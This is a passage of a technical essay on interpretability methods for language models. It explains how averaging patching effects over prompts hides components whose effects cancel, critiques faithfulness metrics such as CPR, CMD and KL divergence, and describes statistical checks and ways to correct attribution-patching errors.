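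Méloux and colleagues switched from mean ablation to patching on the year-completion task in an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters. The resulting circuit had a Jaccard overlap of 0.571 with the original. Replacing the mean score over prompts with the median as well reduced the overlap to 0.086. In GPT-2 small on IOI, neither change altered the circuit. Using the median doesn't fix sign cancellation, since head P's median effect is 0.05, the same as its mean. These experiments compare rankings and circuits, so they don't show whether the type of ablation changes the amount of cancellation.

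### The missing count

Nobody appears to have counted the components that have large absolute effects and a mean effect near zero but aren't in any published circuit. Kramár and colleagues relate cancellation to the size of the effects, but they don't compare the components with a known circuit. Edges moved in Haklay and colleagues' rankings because effects cancelled between positions.

The IOI circuit would be a natural place to start, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues have already patched all 144 heads individually on 1,000 prompt pairs. They rank the heads by signed mean. Averaging the absolute values of the same effects would show how many of the 118 heads outside the circuit have effects as large as those of the heads inside it.

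A similar count is possible in other studies if the individual scores were saved. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which looks for circuits in protein language models, averages each component's scores over 500 prompt pairs before taking the absolute value. A count for that paper would be less certain because its scores are estimated from gradients.

The usual definitions give researchers little reason to look for components whose opposite effects cancel across prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still defines a component's effect on a behaviour as the signed average over prompts.

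## What averaged faithfulness scores miss

After choosing a circuit, researchers test its faithfulness by ablating everything else. This test could reveal an important missing component, but the usual score is also an average over prompts, so it barely changes if that component's effects cancel.

### A ratio of means

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

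Here m is the metric averaged over the test prompts, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated). A circuit scores 1 if its mean metric equals the full model's and 0 if it equals the empty circuit's.

If the ablated values come from prompts with the opposite answer, the empty circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, so m(∅) is negative. Suppose m(G) is 3.0 and m(∅) is −3.0, and a circuit lacks only the earlier head P, which has an effect of +0.8 on half of the prompts and −0.7 on the rest. Suppose also that effects add, so leaving out P subtracts exactly P's effect from each prompt's logit difference. The circuit's mean is then 3.0 − 0.05 = 2.95, and its faithfulness is (2.95 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.99. But the logit difference falls by 0.8 on half of the prompts and rises by 0.7 on the other half, an average absolute change of 0.75.

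A discovery method that ranks components by mean effect discards P, and the faithfulness of 0.99 is not independent evidence that P didn't matter. If effects are additive, the loss of faithfulness is P's mean effect divided by m(G) − m(∅), so the faithfulness test repeats the measurement that led the researcher to discard P.

A better discovery method that kept P would also raise f by only 0.008 for doing so. Differences this small are hard to detect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates how much two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can differ because of the choice of 200 test prompts. The median estimate was 0.056, nearly seven times the gain from keeping P.

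The errors from omitting several such heads can also add up on a single prompt. Suppose a circuit lacks ten heads like P, each equally likely to help or hurt on any prompt, independently of the others. Its faithfulness is still 0.92. But if the full model's logit difference is 3.0 on every prompt, the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit whenever at least seven of the missing heads would have helped, which happens on 17% of prompts.

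### The IOI circuit on single prompts

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They divided the circuit's mean logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed the percentage for each prompt instead. The middle half of these percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

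Some of this variation follows the order of the names. The circuit recovered more of the logit difference when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first, a difference that an average over both orders hides.

Averaging per-prompt percentages instead of dividing one mean by another gave substantially higher scores, but it doesn't prevent cancellation. If the full model scores 3.0 and the empty circuit scores −3.0 on every prompt, the circuit without P has a faithfulness of 0.87 on half of the prompts and 1.12 on the rest, which again averages 0.99. Per-prompt ratios also become extreme when the model has almost no preference. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the circuit recovers 10,100% of the model's logit difference.

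Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance in faithfulness as well as a high average. If the variance is high, they say, the circuit has been partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst case too. Their results don't show how much any single missing head contributes to the variation, because they ablate everything outside the circuit together.

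### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers use faithfulness both to find the components that improve performance and to find every component with a strong influence, including harmful ones. Some studies mix the two purposes, for example by selecting components for their influence and then judging the circuit by its performance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) therefore has two scores. Both are based on the faithfulness f of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them.

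- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, ∫ f dk, where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

Mueller and colleagues select edges by signed score for CPR and by the absolute value of the final score for CMD.

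CPR and CMD differ most clearly on harmful components. Suppose a head in the example above has an effect of −1.0 on every prompt. A circuit that lacks only this head has a mean of 4.0 and a faithfulness of 7.0 / 6.0 = 1.17. Omitting the head improves the score under CPR but is an error of 0.17 under CMD. On IOI in Gemma-2, one version of EAP-IG achieved a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits did far better on the metric than the full model. Its CMD was 0.04, measured on circuits selected by absolute score.

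The absolute value in CMD matters only when f exceeds 1. Otherwise, CMD equals 1 − CPR for the same circuits. For example, random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

It doesn't help with head P, because

|1 − f| = |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|

The numerator is the absolute difference between two means in which P's positive and negative effects have already offset each other. CMD prevents a score above 1 at one circuit size from offsetting a score below 1 at another, but it does not prevent opposite effects on different prompts from offsetting each other. Selecting edges by the absolute value of their final scores has the same limitation if those scores are signed averages.

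This makes some good CMD scores hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests that removing edges with unstable signs may help a circuit match the full model by suppressing components with strong but inconsistent effects. CMD can't show whether the match also improves on individual prompts.

### The objection to CMD

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, criticise CMD for penalising methods that correctly detect harmful components. These components have high absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness, f.

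Suppose the gap of 6.0 between the empty circuit and the full model comes from seven components. A contributes +4.0, B contributes −2.0, and five others contribute +0.8 each. A method that scores all of them correctly adds A first and B second, so its two-component circuit has a faithfulness of 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33. A method that gives B a score of zero adds A and then one of the +0.8 components, which gives a faithfulness of 4.8 / 6.0 = 0.80. The average distance between faithfulness and 1, over circuits of one to seven components, is 0.33 for the accurate method and 0.17 for the mistaken one.

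Edin and colleagues therefore put their CMD results in an appendix. Their method, GIM, adjusts the gradients in attribution patching to account for components that compensate for one another. It had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG, but its CMD was about the same. They suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful from harmful components, a distinction CMD doesn't measure.

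Mueller and colleagues consider both purposes valid. CPR suits studying what supports a behaviour, and CMD suits explaining the whole algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable. By CMD's standard, a circuit that leaves out B is wrong even though it performs better than the model. The objection still applies to small circuits, which may contain B but not yet the helpful components that offset it.

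This dispute is about components that are harmful on average. If a component's effects cancel, including or omitting it barely changes either score.

### Measures that cannot cancel

To prevent cancellation, a researcher can compare the circuit with the model on each prompt and average the sizes of the differences. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness in this way, as the average of

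|s(M) − s(C)|ᵏ

where s(M) and s(C) are the model's and the circuit's scores on one prompt, and k is 1 or 2. Lower is better. For the circuit without P, this gives 0.75 with k = 1 and 0.565 with k = 2.

Another option is to count how often the circuit and the model choose the same token, which Haklay and colleagues call hard faithfulness. The more common measure, which they call soft faithfulness, divides the circuit's metric by the model's. They consider hard faithfulness more closely tied to behaviour.

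If the circuit fails on ten prompts that the model gets right and succeeds on ten that the model gets wrong, their accuracies are equal, but they disagree on 20 prompts. Disagreements can't cancel in an agreement score, but the score misses any change that leaves the top token the same. Without P, the circuit has logit differences of 2.2 and 3.7, so it prefers the same one of the two names as the model on every prompt, and agreement is 100%. When ten heads like P are missing, agreement falls to 83%.

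KL divergence also captures changes that leave the top token the same. If the model gives each token a probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence on one prompt is

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

summed over all tokens. Some terms can be negative, but the sum can't be. The logarithm of a number x is never greater than x − 1, so log(q/p) ≤ q/p − 1. Multiplying by p and adding over the tokens gives

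Σ p · log(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p = 1 − 1 = 0

The left side is −KL, so KL is at least zero. It equals zero only if p = q for every token, so the average KL over prompts is zero only if the circuit reproduces the model's output on every prompt.

The table compares these measures for a simplified model that chooses between two names and has a logit difference of 3.0 on every prompt. Each circuit lacks one head.

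| Missing head | f | Distance of f from 1 | Mean absolute deviation | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps by 1.0 on every prompt | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| Hurts by 1.0 on every prompt | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.017 |
| Head P | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.014 |

Losing P matters one-twentieth as much as losing either of the other heads when measured by the distance of f from 1, and three-quarters as much when measured by mean absolute deviation. It matters nearly as much as losing the harmful head when measured by KL.

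KL divergence depends on the entire vocabulary, which is a drawback. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites the criticism that it gives too much weight to tokens irrelevant to the task, and also reports task accuracy.

An average of KL values can still hide rare failures by diluting them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the divergence for three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs.

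| Circuit | Mean KL | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of a token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.6%. Mixing the prompts freely probably raised these figures, because a corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in its object and place as well as its names.

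The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to these objects. The year-completion circuit was more reliable, and its top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

### KL divergence in circuit discovery

Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence as its metric. As Syed and colleagues explain, the divergence is zero when nothing is ablated, and this is its minimum because it can't be negative. The gradient at that minimum is zero. For example, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is q − p, and q = p in the unmodified model. EAP multiplies each edge's change in activation by this gradient, so every edge scores zero. They therefore used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference.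 Integrated gradients can avoid the problem because it also uses gradients at points away from the unmodified run.

ACDC can use KL divergence because it runs each patch and measures the result. In symbols, its rule for removing an edge is

KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

where H is the current graph, H′ is that graph without the edge, and τ is the threshold for the average increase. Before the first removal, H is the full model and KL(G, H) is zero, so the difference can't be negative on any prompt and nothing can cancel.

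After that, removing an edge may bring the output closer to the model's on some prompts. Suppose earlier removals have lowered the logit difference in the two-name model from 3.0 to 2.5 on every prompt. Removing P's contribution would change it to 1.7 on half the prompts and 3.2 on the rest. The divergence would rise by 0.051 on the first half and fall by 0.006 on the second, an average increase of 0.023. These changes partly cancel, but much less than the changes in logit difference do. Whether ACDC keeps P would depend on its threshold.

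Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered the edges of published circuits when it used KL divergence and when it used each task's own metric. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL and 0.59 with the logit difference on IOI. On the year-completion task, it scored 0.85 with KL and 0.46 with the task's metric. On Python documentation, the two scores were almost equal.

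These gains don't measure how much KL helps with cancellation across prompts. When ACDC uses the logit difference, it drops any edge if removing it improves performance, so it missed the negative heads in the IOI circuit, which consistently hurt performance. Even with KL, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. The published IOI circuit is also an imperfect reference for scoring, because Wang and colleagues found it from average effects. If they missed an edge because its effects cancelled, a method that finds that edge is penalized for it.

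They also tried making ACDC match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, and found this unstable. When the current graph's logit difference is above the model's, ACDC discards components that it would keep if the difference were below the model's, so the result depends on the order in which it tests the edges.

### When the mean is enough

Leaving out P is reasonable if the claim is only that a circuit accounts for the model's average performance on a particular set of prompts. The mean is also a suitable measure for someone who wants to remove parts of a model while preserving its average score.

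This defence depends on the mix of prompts. If P helped on 80% of them instead of half, its mean effect would be 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, and leaving it out would lower faithfulness in the example to 0.92. The defence also assumes that the average metric is what matters. Without ten heads like P, the circuit keeps 92% of the gap in average logit difference but gets 17% of the answers wrong.

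Components with mean effects near zero can also have a large average effect together if their effects aren't additive. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so its average score can detect this joint effect, which scores measured one component at a time would miss.

The defence fails if the circuit is meant to explain how the model answers individual prompts, or why it gets some of them wrong. It also fails if someone wants to use the circuit to guarantee the model's behaviour. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of editing a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, to bring it closer to human values. The model in training may find the cases where the edit fails, even if they were rare in the test set.

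## How to report effects prompt by prompt

A researcher who has patched a component on 500 prompts already has 500 effects, so reporting them takes little extra work. It is harder to tell whether a mixture of positive and negative effects follows any pattern.

### Storing and summarising the effects

The same procedure works for exact patching, ablation and gradient estimates:

1. Choose the prompts, metric and intervention, and write down the expected result.
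2. Store the effects in a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each component, before adding or averaging anything. Keep both answers' logits as well, so that anyone can change the metric later.
3. Record each prompt's properties beside its row, such as its template, the order of the names, the correct answer and the corrupted partner.
4. For each component, report the mean, the mean absolute effect, the standard deviation, the share of prompts with each sign, and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles.
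5. Plot each component's mean against its mean absolute effect.
6. For components that stand out, read the 10 or 20 prompts with the most positive effects and the same number with the most negative.

The matrix of effects by prompt is usually small. With 1,000 prompts, it takes up about 0.6 megabytes for 144 heads and about 2.4 gigabytes for all 602,112 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. A small cutoff, such as 0.01, is helpful when counting signs, with the share of prompts whose absolute effect is below it reported separately. Otherwise a head that does almost nothing may appear to help on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half.

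In the plot, the mean is on the horizontal axis and the mean absolute effect is on the vertical axis. The mean absolute effect is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, so every point lies on or above a V with its tip at zero. Components whose effects all share a sign lie on the arms of the V, and inactive components lie at the tip. Components whose effects cancel lie high above the tip, as the earlier head P would at (0.05, 0.75). Components with cancellation ratio r lie on the lines y = |x| / (1 − r), so a ratio of 0.9 gives lines ten times as steep as the arms. Components that act on few prompts can lie near the tip too, so it helps to colour the points by their most extreme percentile.

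Reporting effects prompt by prompt does not help if the intervention or the metric is faulty. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined a natural but incorrect way to ablate a head in GPT-2 small, zeroing one slice of the attention layer's output. The layer has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the slice contains a little of every head's output. The resulting effects barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

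Huang also shows why accuracy is a poor metric here. GPT-2 small's accuracy on an arithmetic task was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. On a copying task it was 99.5%, and the probability of the correct answer could fall a lot without changing the model's answers. The log-probability of the correct answer varied on both tasks. Accuracy is even cruder on a single prompt, where the effect can only be −1, 0 or +1.

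Extreme values can also come from the way a score is defined. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this often explains why a circuit with a good average score does extremely badly on some prompts, and they consider such variation largely benign. One cause is dividing by a number close to zero, which storing raw logit differences avoids.

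### Telling sign differences from noise

Exact patching has almost no measurement error, but the sign of an effect may depend on the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one. A researcher can check this by patching the same clean prompt with several corrupted prompts. The table shows invented effects for two heads.

| Head | Clean prompt | Effects with four corrupted partners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
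| X | 1 | +0.8, +0.6, +0.7, +0.9 | +0.75 |
| X | 2 | −0.7, −0.9, −0.6, −0.8 | −0.75 |
| Y | 1 | +0.8, −0.7, +0.9, −0.8 | +0.05 |
| Y | 2 | −0.9, +0.6, −0.6, +0.7 | −0.05 |

Both heads have a mean effect of 0 and a mean absolute effect of 0.75 over the eight pairs. Averaging each clean prompt's effects over its partners before taking the absolute value gives 0.75 for X but 0.05 for Y. X helps on the first clean prompt and hurts on the second, whichever partner is used. Y does affect the individual pairs, but the signs of its effects can't be predicted from the clean prompt alone. The 120 IOI pairs that Kramár and colleagues used already have this structure.

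Control components show how much the metric changes when a researcher disturbs an arbitrary part of the model. Huang selected the five heads with the highest mean effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them again on 100 others, where their average effect was 0.412 nats. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. None of these sets reached 0.412. But it was unclear whether the five selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value for that comparison was 0.078 and rose to 0.274 in a larger run.

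Huang compared signed means, which would miss heads whose effects cancel. For those heads, a researcher can compare the mean absolute effect with that of other heads in the same layer.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses another control to test what information the patch carries. It patches the same heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule and number of examples but different random tokens, so any remaining effect must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The paper also patches an equal number of random heads from outside the set it found to be significant. If researchers judge significance by mean effects, a control group chosen this way could include heads with large effects that cancel across prompts.

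Reading the prompts at both ends will usually suggest several features that might explain the signs. If a researcher tries 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, one will pass by chance on average. To avoid this, the researcher can:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves, keeping different versions of the same prompt together.
2. Search the first half freely for a feature that separates positive from negative effects.
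3. Write down one feature and the sign expected in each group.
4. Check that prediction on the second half, once.

The template is a sensible feature to try first, because Wu and colleagues found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits.

### The Gail and Simon test

In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for treatments that may help some groups of patients and harm others. The same test can check whether a component helps on one group of prompts and hurts on another. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects in opposite directions. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, describe the calculation:

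1. For each group, compute the mean effect d and its standard error s, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.
2. Add up (d/s)² over the groups with a positive mean effect, and separately over those with a negative one.
3. Reject the null hypothesis only if both sums exceed a critical value.

The result depends on the smaller sum, so a very strong effect in one direction can't make up for a weak one in the other. With two groups, the formula in Held (2024), *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives a p-value equal to half the upper-tail probability of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the one-sided p-value for the group with the weaker evidence. For significance at the 5% level, one group's mean must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other's at least 1.645 below.

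The choice of metric can change the result. In one of Gail and Simon's examples, a treatment's effects on the share of patients free of disease after three years were +0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151 in four groups. Held's formula gives a p-value of 0.09 for these effects, but 0.03 when the effects in the same groups are expressed as logarithms of relative hazards, which compare how quickly the disease returned.

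The test often misses real differences in clinical trials. Boos and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients in six situations where the treatment helped some groups and harmed others. The test detected these opposite effects in 4% to 16% of trials in four of the situations, and in 54% and 76% in the other two. It did worst when a large effect in one direction opposed many small effects in the other. Circuit researchers can often overcome this problem by running more prompts.

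*Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* advises readers to disbelieve most apparent reversals between groups of patients, because they have usually failed to replicate. There is less reason to doubt reversals in the effects of attention heads, since training tends to balance helpful effects against harmful ones. They are still worth replicating, and patching a new set of prompts takes much less work than running a new trial.

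The test is valid only if the groups don't depend on the effects. If the effects on 100 prompts are normally distributed around zero, and a researcher puts the positive ones in one group and the negative ones in the other, each group's mean will be about nine standard errors from zero and the test will reject the null hypothesis every time. The standard errors also assume independent prompts, so averaging over versions of the same prompt first is safer. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small requires a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 / 144, which each group's mean meets only if it is at least about 3.4 standard errors from zero.

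### A head that favours option A

Suppose a researcher zero-ablates a head on 200 two-option questions. The correct answer is A on 100 questions and B on 100, and the metric is the correct option's logit minus the wrong one's. When A is correct, the effects are +0.9 on 20 questions, +0.6 on 60 and +0.3 on 20. When B is correct, they are −0.8 on 20 questions, −0.5 on 60 and −0.2 on 20.

| Questions | Mean | Mean absolute | Standard deviation | Positive | Negative |
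|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 50% | 50% |
| A correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 100% | 0% |
| B correct | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0% | 100% |

The head has a cancellation ratio of 0.91, which is also what random signs would produce on a set of this size. The researcher finds the pattern by reading the prompts with the most extreme effects. On the first half of the data, the questions with the most positive effects all have A as the answer, and those with the most negative all have B, so the researcher predicts the same division on the second half, which has 50 questions of each kind. If the group means are again 0.60 and −0.50, each with a standard error of 0.19 / √50 = 0.027, they are about 22 and 19 standard errors from zero, and the Gail and Simon test gives a p-value that is practically zero.

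This still leaves two explanations. The head may favour the letter A, or the questions with A as the answer may happen to differ in some other way. To tell these apart, the researcher can swap the two options in every question and repeat the ablation. If each question's effect changes sign, the head is responding to the letter. The researcher can then measure A's logit minus B's, which makes every effect positive, with a mean of 0.55.

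*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) lists always choosing the same option as one possible reason that a head gets only about 25% of four-option questions right. By contrast, the Chinchilla heads that Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads raise the logit of whichever letter is correct, using information that other heads collect from the text of the correct answer. Such heads should have positive effects in both groups.

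*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) shuffles the options of each question to make three new versions, and counts a neuron as relevant to the task only if its effect has a consistent sign across them. This rule would discard a neuron that always favours A, which is reasonable when looking for knowledge of the subject, but not when studying why a model chooses A too often.

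In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly swapped the options in four-option questions, using Qwen3-32B. They then replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with its value from the original order. With this replacement, the model chose the letter that was correct before the swap in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without it. The layer's output therefore seems to carry information about the letter. But this replacement was typically about five times as large as the ones in their main experiment, so its size may explain part of the result.

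### Changing the target after seeing the mean

A researcher who expected a positive mean and found one near zero can try many other statistics. The mean absolute effect is always positive unless the component has no effect on any prompt, and some group of prompts will almost always have a positive mean. These results can suggest a new hypothesis, but they don't support the original one.

Hu and colleagues faced this problem twice. They first studied why rewording a question sometimes makes a model's answer wrong. They replaced an attention layer's output on the reworded question with its output on the original question, and did the reverse. They scored each layer by averaging the gain from the first replacement and the loss from the second, in logits. A layer chosen for its high average score on one set of questions scored only 0.018 on other questions, with an interval from −0.061 to 0.103.

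They then looked more closely at layer 54 in the earlier data. Its score over 357 rewordings was 0.045, but the average combined very different results:

| Rewordings | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 357 | 0.045 |
| Answer still correct, with a smaller margin | 154 | 0.375 |
| Answer still correct, with a larger margin | 160 | −0.400 |
| Answer became wrong | 11 | 1.180 |

These groups depend on what each rewording did to the answer, so some of the contrast between them comes from how they were defined. Restoring the layer's original output tends to undo the rewording's effect, whether that effect was good or bad. The groups therefore can't serve as evidence in a Gail and Simon test.

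Hu and colleagues treated the result as a new hypothesis about failures and fixed the layer and method before testing 250 new questions. The replacement corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, while none of 108 random changes of the same size corrected any. Averaged over all rewordings of the new questions, the effect was still indistinguishable from zero. They report the new result alongside the failed test. Each type of rewording produced only 6 to 11 wrong answers, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

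Their other experiment tested whether a hint in the prompt affects the model even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. They took part of the change that the hint caused in the model's internal state and added it to a run in which the same text appeared as unrelated material. They had predicted that this patch would raise the log-probability of the hinted answer on average, but the mean change over 82 maths and health questions was −0.002, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.010.

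The effect was positive on 27 questions and negative on 55. On the 62 health questions, 17 effects were positive and 45 were negative, but the mean was very slightly positive, so the positive effects must have been more than 2.6 times as large on average as the negative ones.

Hu and colleagues then tried to predict the sign of the effect for each question from the gradient, as attribution patching does to estimate an effect. They were right on 73 of the 82 questions (89%), whereas always guessing "negative" would have been right on 55 (67%). Because they chose this measure after the mean test failed, they call it "a change of inferential target" and say it needs independent confirmation. The gradient uses the same internal state, direction and metric as the patch, so its accuracy shows mainly that the patch acts almost linearly. The gradient doesn't identify any property of the questions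 that determines the sign.

Researchers can avoid the problem by naming both the mean effect and the mean absolute effect as main results before running any experiments. If they later find an unexpected pattern of signs, they can label it exploratory and test it on new prompts, as Hu and colleagues did with the reworded questions but not with the hints.

### Cost and accuracy of per-prompt effects

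Exact patching of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 patched runs, which is manageable for a model of that size. Patching its 36,864 neurons would take about 37 million runs. Attribution patching takes far less compute and also gives a score for each prompt.

A researcher can combine these estimates with the verification step in AtP*, where Kramár and colleagues check the highest-ranked components by exact patching. For a per-prompt report, the researcher would rank the neurons by mean absolute estimate, patch the top 500 exactly on every prompt, and store those effects in the matrix. For 1,000 prompts this takes 500,000 runs, about 1.4% of the number needed to patch every neuron on every prompt.

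Errors matter more for single prompts than for a signed average, where random errors partly cancel. They matter most when they change the sign of an effect. An error of 0.3 might be tolerable in a ranking, but if a component's true effect on a prompt is −0.1 and the estimate is +0.2, a harmful effect is reported as helpful.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a way to detect such errors without exact patching. Most of the error in attribution patching comes from the curvature that later layers introduce. If δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the main correction is ½δᵀHδ. The reliability score compares the size of this correction with the size of the estimate ê:

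R = |½δᵀHδ| / |ê|

The corrected estimate is ê(1 + R) if the correction has the same sign as the estimate, and ê(1 − R) if it has the opposite sign. The correction can therefore change the estimate's sign only if R is greater than 1. In the example above, the correction would be −0.3 and R would be 1.5. R leaves out higher-order terms, so a low R doesn't guarantee that the estimate has the right sign.

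In Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. The paper also applies the correction itself, in either one step or five smaller ones. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of the exact effects.

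| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for two of the IOI models but hardly helps with factual completion. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots. One step takes two backward passes per head and prompt, and five steps take ten. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged heads on IOI in GPT-2 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

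Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches to correct estimates for components that nobody has patched. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons share a sign. Their method, Guided-AP, exploits this in three steps:

1. Patch a small sample of neurons exactly, drawn evenly from those with small and large estimates.
2. Find the median error in the sample and add it to every estimate that remains unchecked.
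3. Spend the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this method used 256 exact patches per layer. It reduced the average error on single prompts by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same computing time only on checking the largest estimates. The remaining error was about 1% of the total absolute effect. However, the method adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, which can reverse the sign of the smallest ones, and a lower average error doesn't show that more signs are correct. Sign counts should therefore exclude near-zero effects.

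Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Adding that error to the component's signed average on new prompts reduced the averages' error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, possibly because the exact patches had covered only components with large estimates. Where the correction helps, Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that after 500 to 2,700 prompts it will have saved as much computation as it required.

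A more accurate signed average still doesn't reveal sign cancellation, and the estimation errors can cancel too. If a component's estimate is 0.3 too high on half of the prompts and 0.3 too low on the rest, its average error is zero even though every estimate is off by 0.3. Guided-AP therefore uses the expected absolute error to decide which components to patch exactly.

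## Circuits for single prompts and for groups of prompts

Researchers can report effects prompt by prompt, but most discovery methods return one circuit for the whole dataset. They can instead divide the prompts into groups and look for a circuit for each group, or for a single prompt. With one clean prompt and one corrupted partner, each component has only one effect, so effects can't cancel across prompts.

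The disadvantage of dividing prompts into groups is that each group's mean is noisier. With 600 prompts in eight equal groups, the random error in each group's mean is √8, or about 2.8, times as large as in the mean over all 600.

### One circuit for two tasks

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao mixed prompts from two tasks to see what a single circuit would contain. One task was adding two numbers. In the other, called entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and names the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges each time, and measured faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

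| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit nearly or completely fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore compatible with two different mechanisms.

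The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so 57% of the arithmetic circuit's edges are missing from the mixed one, although faithfulness on arithmetic did not fall. Dilution probably explains many of these losses, because mixing halves the mean score of an edge that matters only for arithmetic. Others may have been lost because they helped on one task and hurt on the other. The edge counts don't distinguish the two explanations.

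A mixed circuit doesn't always work on both tasks. When Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

### Variants of one task

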